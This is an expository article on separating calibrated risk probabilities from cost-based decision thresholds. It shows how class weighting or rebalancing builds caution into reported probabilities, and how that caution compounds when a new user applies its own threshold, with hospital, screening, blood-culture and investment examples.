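# Reusing a cautious advisory model when the costs of error differ

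## Probabilities, costs and thresholds

An advisory model estimates how likely an outcome is and leaves the decision to the user. A hospital may use one to estimate the chance that a patient has a particular disease, and a lender to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. The decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the probability does not include. Decision theory treats the two separately. The probability summarises the evidence, and the user supplies the costs of each mistake. A short formula converts those costs into a threshold, the probability at or above which the user should act.

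Separating probabilities from the decision threshold matters most when a model passes to a new user, such as from a hospital to a screening programme, because the new user's mistakes have different consequences. Whether the model is still useful depends on how its designers made it cautious. They may have lowered the threshold, or they may have raised the reported probabilities themselves (built-in caution).

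### From two costs to one threshold

Suppose a model reports a probability *p* that a patient has a serious illness. An emergency department doctor and someone who runs a screening programme read the same report, and each must either refer the patient to a specialist or wait. Referring a healthy patient is a false positive, with a cost $c_{FP}$. Waiting when the patient is ill is a false negative, with a cost $c_{FN}$. For now, correct decisions have no cost.

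A user who refers makes a mistake only if the patient is healthy, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of referring is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. A user who waits makes a mistake only if the patient is ill, so the expected cost of waiting is $p\,c_{FN}$. Referring is at least as cheap as waiting when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}.$$

Collecting the terms in *p* gives $c_{FP} \le p\,(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$, and so the user should refer when

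$$p \ge t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive the rule this way and apply it to a student who may drop out of college. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should step in once the probability of dropping out reaches 0.091. Doctors call the same rule the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it as $P_t = 1/(1+B/H)$, where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The two formulas are identical because *B* is the cost of missing a patient who has the disease and *H* is the cost of treating someone needlessly.

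Dividing through by $c_{FP}$ gives $t = 1/(1+r)$, where *r* is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. The decision depends on the costs only through this ratio. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed this for a full table of four costs, one for each pairing of decision and truth. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every entry, does not change the best decisions. The formula also allows correct decisions to have costs, because it uses the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one.

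| Cost ratio *r* | Threshold *t* | Best action at a probability of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.20 | Wait |
| 9 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 19 | 0.05 | Refer |
| 99 | 0.01 | Refer |

The ratio is also the number of unnecessary referrals a user will accept to find one ill patient. Of 100 people who each have a 10% risk, about 10 are ill and 90 are healthy, so a user who thinks them barely worth referring accepts nine unnecessary referrals for each ill patient found. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so the doctor in effect considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

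Most of the thresholds in the table are well below one half, so users will often act when the outcome is probably absent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The threshold rises above one half when false alarms are the worse error. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a case in which a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, and the threshold is 0.8.

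The formula covers only a choice between two actions with no further test available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds testing as a third option, which requires two thresholds, one at which to start testing and a higher one at which to treat without testing. The formula also assumes that the probabilities and the costs are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of patients who take drugs to prevent a second blood clot. If the second clot is both the disease to be predicted and the harm to be avoided, a careless analysis counts it twice.

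### Why users' costs differ

Emergency departments belong near the bottom of the table. The American Heart Association's *2021 Chest Pain Guidelines* call patients "low risk" only if their chance of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days is below 1%. If we treat 1% as the point at which a doctor should do more than send the patient home, it implies a cost ratio of 99. That ratio seems natural for an emergency department, where patients whose condition is missed may die within days.

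Screening tests people who feel well. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which recommends the country's screening programmes, warns in *The pros and cons of screening* that a false positive can bring needless worry and invasive tests or treatment. UK NSC (2026) adds overdiagnosis, the detection of a condition that would never have caused harm. The formula handles overdiagnosis poorly, because the condition is present and the referral counts as a true positive. Vickers and colleagues address this by having their model predict only high-grade cancer, so that finding a low-grade cancer counts as an error.

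Public bodies sometimes revise a threshold openly. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises urgent cancer referral based on the share of people with given symptoms who turn out to have cancer. Few recommendations in its previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5%. The committee wanted earlier diagnosis, weighed the clinical and financial costs of referring more people, and chose 3%, with a lower but unstated figure for children. In the terms used here, the revision raised the cost ratio from 19 or less to about 32 without changing any patient's risk.

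Users of a single model can disagree just as widely about the threshold. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that no trade-off is correct for everyone, and that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may each reasonably want a different one.

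Some of this variation comes from what the user can do and has little to do with temperament. Vickers and colleagues consider a drug that causes a serious side effect, as bad as the heart attack it is meant to prevent, in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk of at least 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. Two clinics with the same values but different treatments will therefore need different thresholds.

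The costs of error also differ between investors. Suppose a model reports the probability that a company will default on its bonds, and the decision is whether to sell. A retail investor who holds most of a retirement account in those bonds could lose irreplaceable savings by keeping them, but gives up only a little interest by selling unnecessarily. A pension fund with hundreds of holdings loses little from one default, but selling a large position lowers the price and forgoes income the fund needs to pay pensions. On these assumptions, the retail investor has the higher cost ratio and should sell at a lower probability. But the ratio can't be inferred from whether an investor is retail or institutional, because a fund whose trustees must answer publicly for every default might have the higher one.

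### Calibration and discrimination

The threshold rule picks the action with the lower expected loss only if *p* is the right probability. Calibration is the agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 turn out to be ill. Discrimination is the model's separate ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. Ties count as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when the model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one.

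A small example shows how much the two properties can diverge. It applies two models to three groups of 100 patients, each with a different level of risk.

| Group | Patients who turn out to be ill | Model A reports | Model B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 of 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Middle risk | 8 of 100 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| High risk | 20 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both models rank the groups correctly by risk, which is the best ranking possible from group membership alone, and both have an AUROC of 0.72. The AUROC is below 1 because a few patients in the safer groups are ill and most in the riskiest group are not. However, Model B's risk estimates are three times the true risk for every group. A user with a cost ratio of 9 refers patients whose estimated risk is at least 10%. With Model A, this user refers only the high-risk group, but with Model B the user also refers the middle group,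 whose true risk of 8% is below the threshold.

Conversely, calibration does not measure how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. A model that assigned a probability of 0.10 to all 300 patients would be calibrated, since 30 of them are ill, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

Some real models resemble Model B. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had compared on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the usual threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and QRISK2-2011 would select 110. The language models that Yamin and colleagues tested on emergency triage cases had AUROCs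 between 0.95 and 0.99, but most of them also gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

Each user of a calibrated model can apply their own costs after training. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) contrasts this with cost-sensitive learning, which builds the costs in during training. The formula works well in practice when the calibration is good. In one test in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the cost per case was only about 6% higher with the formula's threshold than with a threshold fitted to past data.

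Developers encourage honest probabilities by using strictly proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines such a rule as a penalty whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports the probability she believes. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2 and reports *q* expects a penalty of 0.16 + (*q* − 0.2)², so reporting anything other than 0.2 raises her expected penalty. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood, the most popular way to fit a probability model. Ordinary training of this kind therefore aims to estimate the probability, without accounting for any user's costs of error.

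### Costs and base rates

A hospital and a screening programme usually also differ in their base rate, the share of the people they see who have the illness. A change in the base rate changes the probability but not the threshold, whereas a change in costs changes only the threshold.

Elkan proved how the probability should move. Write *b* for the old base rate and *b′* for the new one. In terms of odds (the probability of illness divided by the probability of health), the result is

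$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a model that is well calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients have the illness is moved to a screening programme where 2% do. Findings that meant a probability of 0.50 in the hospital mean about 0.075 in the programme. If the threshold for referral is 0.05 in the hospital and 0.10 in the programme, the programme should wait, because 0.075 is below 0.10. It will refer by mistake if it changes the threshold but still uses the hospital's probability, because 0.50 is above 0.10. It will also refer by mistake if it corrects the probability but keeps the hospital's threshold, because 0.075 is above 0.05.

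Elkan's formula assumes that ill patients present the same evidence in both places, and that healthy patients do too. Screening fits this assumption less well because it looks for illness before symptoms appear. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a milder problem. University hospitals may see more patients with the disease than regional hospitals, and a model's inputs often explain only part of the difference.

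Arguments about screening often conflate costs and base rates. A calibrated probability already reflects how rare the illness is, so a programme that also raised its threshold because the illness is rare would count rarity twice. UK NSC stresses that programmes test large numbers of people, so the harm from wrong results adds up. That is true of the total harm, but the false-positive cost should reflect the harm of each unnecessary referral, including any delay it causes other patients when clinics are full.

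The common method of choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index introduces the same confusion. The index is the share of ill patients the model catches plus the share of healthy patients it clears, minus one. Van Calster and colleagues note in their 2024 guidance that this method implicitly assumes that the best threshold equals the base rate. In the example above, it would give the hospital a threshold of 0.20 and the programme one of 0.02. The implied cost ratio would rise from 4 to 49 although nobody had reconsidered the harm of either error.

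Designers can also account for the costs of error by changing the base rate in the training data. Many learning methods produce classifiers that act at a probability of 0.50, and a designer who wants action at 0.05 can rebalance the data instead of changing the threshold. Elkan's theorem on rebalancing shows that this requires keeping every ill patient and one in nineteen of the healthy ones. An ideal learner trained on those data would assign 0.50 to a patient whose true risk is 0.05. Elkan recommended against rebalancing, partly because it has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision tree methods produce, and advised developers to train on the original data and apply the costs afterwards. Rebalancing also means that a later user cannot tell from a reported 0.50 alone whether half of such patients are ill or the designer removed eighteen of every nineteen healthy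 examples.

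## Caution in the threshold and caution in the probability

A designer who wants users to act on a 5% risk can do this in two ways. The model can report 0.05 and users can act at a threshold of 0.05, or the model can report 0.50 for the same patient and users can act at a threshold of 0.50. Both systems have the same risk posture, meaning that they prioritise avoiding missed illness over avoiding false alarms to the same degree. In the first system, the posture is in the threshold, and the model reports its actual estimate. The second has built-in caution, meaning that the posture is in the reported probability, which no longer equals the estimate.

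A user whose costs never change cannot tell the two systems apart by the actions they lead to. Suppose a designer converts every estimate into a report with a strictly increasing function. If the designer converts the threshold with the same function, every patient stays on the same side of it. The AUROC is also the same for both systems, because the ranking of patients has not changed.

### How a training weight raises the report

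The standard way to build caution into a model is to give positive cases extra weight in training. Take the logarithmic score and multiply the penalty on positive cases by *w*. For a patient whose true probability of illness is *p*, a report of *q* then has the expected penalty

$$-w\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The penalty is lowest where its derivative with respect to *q* is zero, which gives $wp(1-q)=(1-p)q$. Solving for *q* gives the best report:

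$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

The result is simpler in odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=w\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight multiplies every patient's odds by *w*. Caplin, Martin and Marx prove in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) that the same formula holds for every differentiable strictly proper score, so a designer who uses the Brier score gets the same distortion.

The report reaches 0.5, or odds of 1, when the true odds are 1/*w* and the true probability is 1/(1 + *w*). This is the threshold formula with *w* in place of the cost ratio. So if a designer sets *w* to the user's cost ratio and tells the user to act at 0.5, the user will make the same decisions they would have made from an honest estimate. With *w* = 19, the threshold on the true probability is 0.05.

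| True risk | Best report with *w* = 19 | Action if the user compares the true risk with 0.05 | Action if the user compares the report with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 68% | Refer | Refer |
| 40% | 93% | Refer | Refer |

The actions agree in every row, but the reported probabilities are far from the actual risks. Someone who took the 68% literally would think the patient was probably ill, although nine in ten such patients are healthy.

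Real networks can follow the formula closely. Caplin and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which had a pneumonia label, with weights equivalent to *w* = 1, 9 and 99. The reports were calibrated only when *w* was 1. With the larger weights they were too high by about the amount the formula predicts, and inverting the formula calibrated them. Each image's final report was an average over 80 networks, which removes much of the random variation in training. A single network might fit the formula less well.

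Some designers want this effect. Lazic (2025), in *A Weighted-Likelihood Framework for Class Imbalance in Bayesian Prediction Models*, recommends weighting partly because 0.5 then often works as the threshold, whereas thresholds analysts choose after fitting a model tend to be unstable. In a simulated example with 100 cases, weighting raised the share of positive cases the model caught from 15% to 69% and left the AUROC at 0.83. Instability is a good objection to thresholds chosen by searching the data for the best cut-off. It is a weaker objection to a threshold based on the user's costs of error, because the user can calculate that threshold before seeing any data.

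Lazic's main example also sets the weights from the rarity of the outcome rather than from anyone's costs. It gives the two classes equal total weight, so *w* is the number of negative cases per positive case. The implied threshold is then the base rate, as with the Youden index, so a model can have built-in caution that nobody chose.

### Other ways to build caution in

Resampling, the rebalancing that Elkan advised against, changes the training data instead of the penalties. Keeping one in every *w* healthy patients, or copying each ill patient until it appears *w* times, has the same effect on an ideal learner as a weight of *w*. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) derives the relation between the true probabilities and those in the resampled data, and uses it to correct the reported probabilities.

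No such formula is available for SMOTE, a popular method that creates new positive cases by interpolating between real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the standard correction for a changed base rate to gradient boosting models (ensembles of decision trees) after SMOTE. The correction did not reduce the average gap between reported probabilities and observed frequencies, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. Recalibration on cases with known outcomes reduced the gap to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that interpolation changes what positive cases look like as well as how common they are, which is plausible.

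Even with plain weighting, a model's reports can differ from the formula. In Liu's experiments with two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets, class weights raised the average calibration gap only from 0.052 to 0.058. The formula gives the report that minimises the weighted penalty at a known *p*, but fitting a flexible model may never involve that trade-off. For instance, a fully grown decision tree splits until each leaf holds training cases of only one class, and reweighting those cases doesn't change the leaf's predicted probability.

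Caution can also come from the people who write the training targets. Suppose experts label a scan "suspicious" whenever they think the risk of cancer is at least 5%. A model trained on those labels estimates the chance that an expert would call the scan suspicious. That chance is close to 1 for both a patient with a 10% risk and one with a 40% risk, so the labels may have erased the difference between them altogether. If the experts write probabilities instead, the model learns their habits of rounding up, which may differ between experts and between diseases. No general formula recovers the actual risk in either case.

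Rewards that punish missed harms more than false alarms can put caution in either the threshold or the probability. If the reward is a strictly proper score with a weight on the positive cases, the weighting formula applies. If the penalty is instead *w*(1 − *q*) when the harm occurs and *q* when it does not, the expected penalty is $wp(1-q)+(1-p)q$. This is a straight line in *q*, so the best report is always 0 or 1. With *w* = 19, the model does best by reporting 1 for every risk above 5%. If the reward depends only on the action, it does not fix the reported number, since any report on the correct side of the threshold earns the same reward.

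### What happens when developers rebalance medical data

Developers very often rebalance data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the field, counted 3,097 publications that propose SMOTE variants or related methods. Developers usually rebalance to keep a classifier from missing a rare outcome, and Liu notes that studies with this aim rarely measure calibration.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured how correcting for class imbalance affects logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They compared unaltered training data with three corrections that equalise the class sizes: discarding random negative cases (undersampling), duplicating random positive cases (oversampling) and SMOTE. Their case study used 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, of whom 20% had a malignancy. The models predicted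 malignancy from age, tumour size and the number of papillary structures (small growths) in the tumour. The researchers fitted the models on four fifths of the women and tested them on the rest. They also simulated 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each, varying the sample size, the number of predictors and the frequency of the outcome.

Every correction made the reported risks much too high. The main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the logarithm of the reported odds to make the reported risks right on average. It is zero for a calibrated model and negative for one that overestimates. If rebalancing multiplies the odds by *w*, the intercept should be −ln *w*, and the results are close to this value.

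| Data | Share with the outcome | *w* that balances the classes | Intercept predicted (−ln *w*) | Intercept found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | 4.2 | −1.4 | −1.3 to −1.5 |
| Simulation | 30% | 2.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | 9 | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | 99 | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

Correction did not improve the models' discrimination. In the tumour data the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without correction, and in the simulations the median AUROC was never lower without correction than with it. Correction raised the share of malignancies that the models detected at a threshold of 0.5 from about 30% to about 70%. But the uncorrected models did about as well once the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Putting the caution in the threshold or in the probability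 led to similar decisions for real patients, as the algebra implies.

The difference appeared when van den Goorbergh and colleagues treated the corrected reports as probabilities. They calculated net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives at the weight the threshold implies. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the corrected models had a negative net benefit, which is worse than treating nobody. Users who apply their own threshold to these reports add their caution to the caution the reports already include.

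Later studies found the same overestimation with most other algorithms, but the effect on discrimination varied. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios and on the records of 34,098 intensive care patients. Correction almost always led to overestimated risks, except that random forests (another kind of tree ensemble) with oversampling were often well calibrated in the simulations, though not on the intensive care records. When only 2% of cases had the outcome, every correction improved the AUROC of random forests and support vector machines, and worsened that of XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. So for some algorithms, correction changes how well the model ranks patients as well as the risks it estimates.

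Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison with eight types of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. AUROC typically fell by 0.01 or less, and the Brier score generally got worse. The formula matched some of their results but not others. For coronary artery disease, it predicts an intercept of −2.1, and logistic regression gave intercepts between −2.0 and −2.2 with all three corrections. For death within 48 hours in intensive care, it predicts −3.0, and gradient boosting came close with undersampling (−3.2) but not with oversampling (−0.9) or SMOTE (−0.4).

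The effect was reversed in one of the ten datasets. The sepsis model predicted survival, the outcome of 92.6% of admissions, so balancing the classes made survival look too unlikely. The intercepts were about +2.5, which again matched the predicted value. Two other datasets provide little evidence about the corrections, because the models had intercepts near −3 even on the original data.

### A test for built-in caution

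Ordinary miscalibration can make a model's probabilities too high, for instance when the model overfits a small sample or relies on old data, so high probabilities do not prove that the model has built-in caution. NICE Framingham overestimated cardiovascular risk, but that alone does not show that its designers considered missed heart disease especially harmful.

A changed base rate is harder to distinguish from a weight, because it can distort the reports in exactly the same way. In the earlier example of a hospital model that moves to a screening programme, Elkan's correction divides the odds by 12.25. Without that correction, the model's reports in the programme look just like those of a model with *w* = 12.25, even though it was trained without weighting. Caplin and colleagues point out that the two corrections are mathematically equivalent but solve different problems, one adjusting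 for the wrong base rate and the other for the incentives in training.

Built-in caution is distinctive because it depends on the costs of error. A model has it if different costs would have led to a different report for the same patient, with the same evidence and base rate. This suggests a test in two steps. The first is to compare the reports with outcomes in the population the model was built for, so that a changed base rate cannot explain a gap between them. The second is to vary only the stated costs and see whether the reports change.

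A tester can vary the costs for a language model by changing them in the prompt and keeping the patient's details the same. A conventional risk model has no input for costs, so the probabilities it reports would stay the same even if they included caution. The tester has to retrain it on the same data with a different weight, as Caplin and colleagues did with the X-rays.

| Reports compared with outcomes | Reports when only the costs change | Interpretation |
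|---|---|---|
| Match | Stay the same | The reports are estimates, and any caution is in the threshold |
| Too high | Rise with the cost of a missed case | Built-in caution |
| Match | Rise with the cost of a missed case | The reports are estimates only at the costs first tested |
| Too high | Stay the same | Ordinary miscalibration, or caution from a source that the tester did not vary |

The last row matters when cautious experts wrote the training labels. Retraining with equal weights would leave their caution in place, and only labels based on actual outcomes would expose it.

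Both steps need enough data. A Vietnamese study, *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (2026), found intercepts from −1.00 to −1.91 and attributed them to aggressive rebalancing. Calibration improved with less rebalancing or none, which supports that explanation. But the test set contained only 13 deaths, so the size of the distortion is very uncertain.

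If the tester knows the weight, they can also measure how much of the error it explains. Caplin and colleagues call a model loss-calibrated if replacing any reported value with another number, everywhere it occurs, would not lower the weighted penalty. Inverting the weighting formula should make such a model's reports match the outcomes, and any remaining gap is ordinary miscalibration.

A weight in the training code does not necessarily mean that the final probabilities are cautious, because a later step may remove its effect. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a cardiac intensive care system that gives positive cases about 22 times the weight of negative ones and then recalibrates. On 5,049 held-out patients, its final probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.001 on average.

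## What goes wrong when a user with different costs takes over

A hospital can use a model with built-in caution for years without trouble. With a weight of 19, for example, doctors who refer patients at a report of 0.5 act at a true risk of 5%, as the hospital intended. Problems arise when another organisation calculates a threshold from its own costs and applies it to the model's reports. The calculation is correct, but the reports already include the hospital's caution, so the new user's decisions reflect that caution as well as its own costs.

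### How the two kinds of caution combine

The weight multiplies every patient's odds by *w*, and a new user's threshold of 1/(1 + *r*) is the same as odds of 1/*r*. Users who mistake the report for the true risk *p* therefore act when

$$w\times\frac{p}{1-p}\ge\frac{1}{r}.$$

Dividing by *w* and converting the odds back to a probability gives

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+wr}.$$

This is the threshold for a cost ratio of *w* times *r*. The hospital's caution and the new user's caution multiply, so the error can be large even when neither is extreme.

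| New user's cost ratio *r* | Threshold the user intends | True risk at which the user acts if *w* = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.28% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.05% |

A user who considers the two errors equally bad will make the same decisions as the hospital. Anyone who considers a missed illness worse than the other error will act at lower risks than the hospital does, even if they worry less about missed illness than the hospital. The hospital's own doctors would make the same mistake if they compared the reports with 5% instead of 0.5.

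The new user cannot tell from the hospital's good results whether the model's probabilities are reliable at a different threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that a model can support the best decisions at one threshold while its probabilities are wrong everywhere else.

An uncorrected base rate makes the error larger, because it also multiplies the odds. In the earlier example of a model that moved from a hospital to a screening programme, the change in base rate inflated the odds by a factor of 12.25. If that model also had a weight of 19 and the programme had a cost ratio of 4, the programme would act once the true risk reached about 0.1%.

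### A hospital model in a screening programme

Suppose a screening programme uses the hospital's model on 10,000 people. The programme considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so it should refer people whose true risk is at least 20%. To isolate the effect of the weight, assume the base rate is already correct and the reports differ from the true risks only because *w* is 19.

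| Group | People | People who are ill | True risk | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 28% |
| Middle risk | 800 | 80 | 10% | 68% |
| High risk | 200 | 80 | 40% | 93% |

If the programme refers everyone whose reported risk is above 20%, it refers all 10,000 people, because even the low-risk group has a reported risk of 28%. The next table gives the cost of this rule and three others, counting each unnecessary referral as 1 and each missed case as 4.

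| Rule | Referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer at a true risk of 20% | 200 | 120 | 260 | 1,160 |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 340 | 1,360 |
| Refer at a report of 0.5, as the hospital does | 1,000 | 840 | 180 | 1,560 |
| Refer at a report of 0.2 | 10,000 | 9,660 | 0 | 9,660 |

Adjusting the threshold to its own costs, which would have been right with an honest estimate, costs the programme more than eight times as much as the correct rule and about seven times as much as having no model at all. Copying the hospital's cut-off of 0.5 would also have been worse than referring nobody, but only slightly.

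The cost of the mistake depends on how many people have a true risk between 1.3% and 20%, which here is 98%. If the low-risk group had a true risk of 0.5% instead of 2%, its reported risk would be about 9% and the programme would not refer it. The mistake would then cost 1,020, compared with 620 for the correct rule and 820 for referring nobody.

Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that a model is better than treating nobody only if the share of flagged people who have the outcome exceeds the threshold. In the screening programme, 3.4% of the people referred are ill, far below the 20% that would justify referring them, so the model does worse than referring nobody. Hoessly adds that overestimated risks are most likely to cause this failure when the threshold is above the base rate, as it is here.

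The programme could still use the reports if it moved its cut-off. A true risk of 20% means odds of 1/4. The weight turns these into odds of 19/4, which correspond to a report of about 0.83. In general, the right cut-off is *w*/(*w* + *r*). The programme knows *r*, but it can calculate the cut-off only if the hospital tells it *w*.

Some cautious models have no weight to pass on to a new user. MetaCost, a method Domingos introduced in 1999, relabels each training case with the lowest-cost decision and then trains the final model on the new labels. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that developers must retrain such a model whenever the costs change.

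### Double counting in a blood-culture model

One medical program combines a training weight with a lowered threshold. Doctors order blood cultures to check a patient's blood for bacteria or fungi, and typically only 5% to 15% are positive. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* (McFadden, Inglis and Reynolds, 2026) describes software that predicts the result from routine blood counts. By default, the software gives positive cultures extra weight in training to balance the two classes, then flags a sample at a report of 0.3 instead of 0.5 because missing an infection is dangerous. It does not recalibrate the reports before applying the threshold.

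The threshold comes from the team's earlier paper, *Machine learning pipeline for blood culture outcome prediction* (McFadden, Inglis and Reynolds, 2023), which describes models trained on 10,965 samples from a hospital in Western Australia, 831 of them positive. Balancing those classes requires a weight of about 12.2. Taken literally, a threshold of 0.3 implies a cost ratio of 2.3. Multiplying the weight by this ratio gives about 28, so under the formula the software should flag samples whose true risk is as low as 3.4%.

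In the 2023 results, the team tested a random forest with balanced weights on 1,245 samples from other laboratories, 107 of them positive. As a rough check, we can combine these counts with the published sensitivity and specificity at three thresholds to estimate how often samples with different reports were positive.

| Report | Samples (approximate) | Positive cultures | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
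| Below 0.3 | 270 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 355 | 13 | 4% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 210 | 27 | 13% |
| 0.5 or above | 410 | 66 | 16% |

Samples just above the threshold were positive about 4% of the time, close to what the formula predicts. The match is worse for reports between 0.4 and 0.5, where the formula predicts 5% to 8%. Even so, a report of 0.3 does not mean a 30% risk. Only about 11% of flagged samples were positive, so by Hoessly's condition, a user whose actual risk threshold was 30% would do better to flag nobody.

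The software therefore applies caution twice, but its default threshold is not necessarily a mistake. In the 2023 test, a threshold of 0.3 caught 99% of positive cultures and flagged about 78% of samples. A hospital that wants to miss almost no infections might accept that many flags. McFadden and colleagues advise users to choose a threshold using local data, and warn that the models may need calibration if users rely on the probabilities directly.

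A new user may change the class weights or the threshold without adjusting the other. If users turn off the class weights, as the software allows, and leave the threshold at 0.3, they will flag samples at a true risk of about 30%, nearly nine times as high as before. The weight also depends on the share of positive cultures in the training data. A hospital where 5% of cultures are positive will get a weight of 19, and one where 15% are positive will get 5.7. With the same default threshold, the formula predicts that they will act at true risks of 2.2% and 7%, although neither has made a decision about costs.

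The costs may also change within a single hospital. *Evaluation of machine learning pipeline for blood culture outcome prediction* (2026) tested the 2023 models on 59 emergency department samples and suggests two ways to use the models. A laboratory could stop further culture testing after a negative prediction, or it could test every sample and send the predicted positives down a faster route. Missing an infection is much worse under the first plan. A laboratory that switched from the first plan to the second would want a higher threshold, but it could not set that threshold from its costs because the models' reports are uncalibrated.

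Other developers have corrected the probabilities before setting a threshold. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease. Oversampling led the model to predict about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. The developers recalibrated it until the predicted and observed totals matched, and then compared thresholds.

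### Cautious forecasts for investors

Built-in caution also compounds when users decide how much to do, and not just whether to act. A standard portfolio formula gives the share of wealth that an investor should put into a risky asset:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{excess return}}{\text{risk aversion}\times\text{variance}}.$$

The excess return is the expected return above that of a safe asset, and the variance is the square of the volatility. Risk aversion measures how much the investor dislikes swings in wealth. It plays a similar role to the cost ratio because it describes the user, not the forecast.

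Suppose an asset has an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, so its variance is 0.04. A retail investor with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 0.05/(5 × 0.04), or 25%, of the portfolio in the asset. An institution with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 62.5%.

Now suppose an advisory firm's software assumes a risk aversion of 2.5 for everyone, and its designers report a return of 2.5% instead of 5% to protect retail clients. Together, the two numbers give those clients the correct share of 25%. But halving the return has the same effect as doubling an investor's risk aversion, so investors who use the forecast with their own risk aversion will hold half the correct share. The institution will hold 31.25%, and retail clients, whose risk aversion is 5, will hold 12.5%.

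The loss is larger for the institution, which is the bolder investor. Under the formula's usual assumptions, access to the asset is worth as much as a guaranteed gain of 0.63% of wealth a year to the retail investor and 1.56% to the institution. Holding half the correct share loses a quarter of that value, or 0.16% of wealth a year for the retail investor and 0.39% for the institution.

Subtracting a fixed margin from every forecast can lead the institution to bet against a good asset. If the designers take off 2.5 percentage points, an asset with an excess return of 2% will seem to have one of −0.5%. Under the formula, the institution will then short the asset, with a position worth 6.25% of its wealth. The designers wanted investors to take less risk, but the short position exposes the institution to a new one.

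### Caution depends on the action

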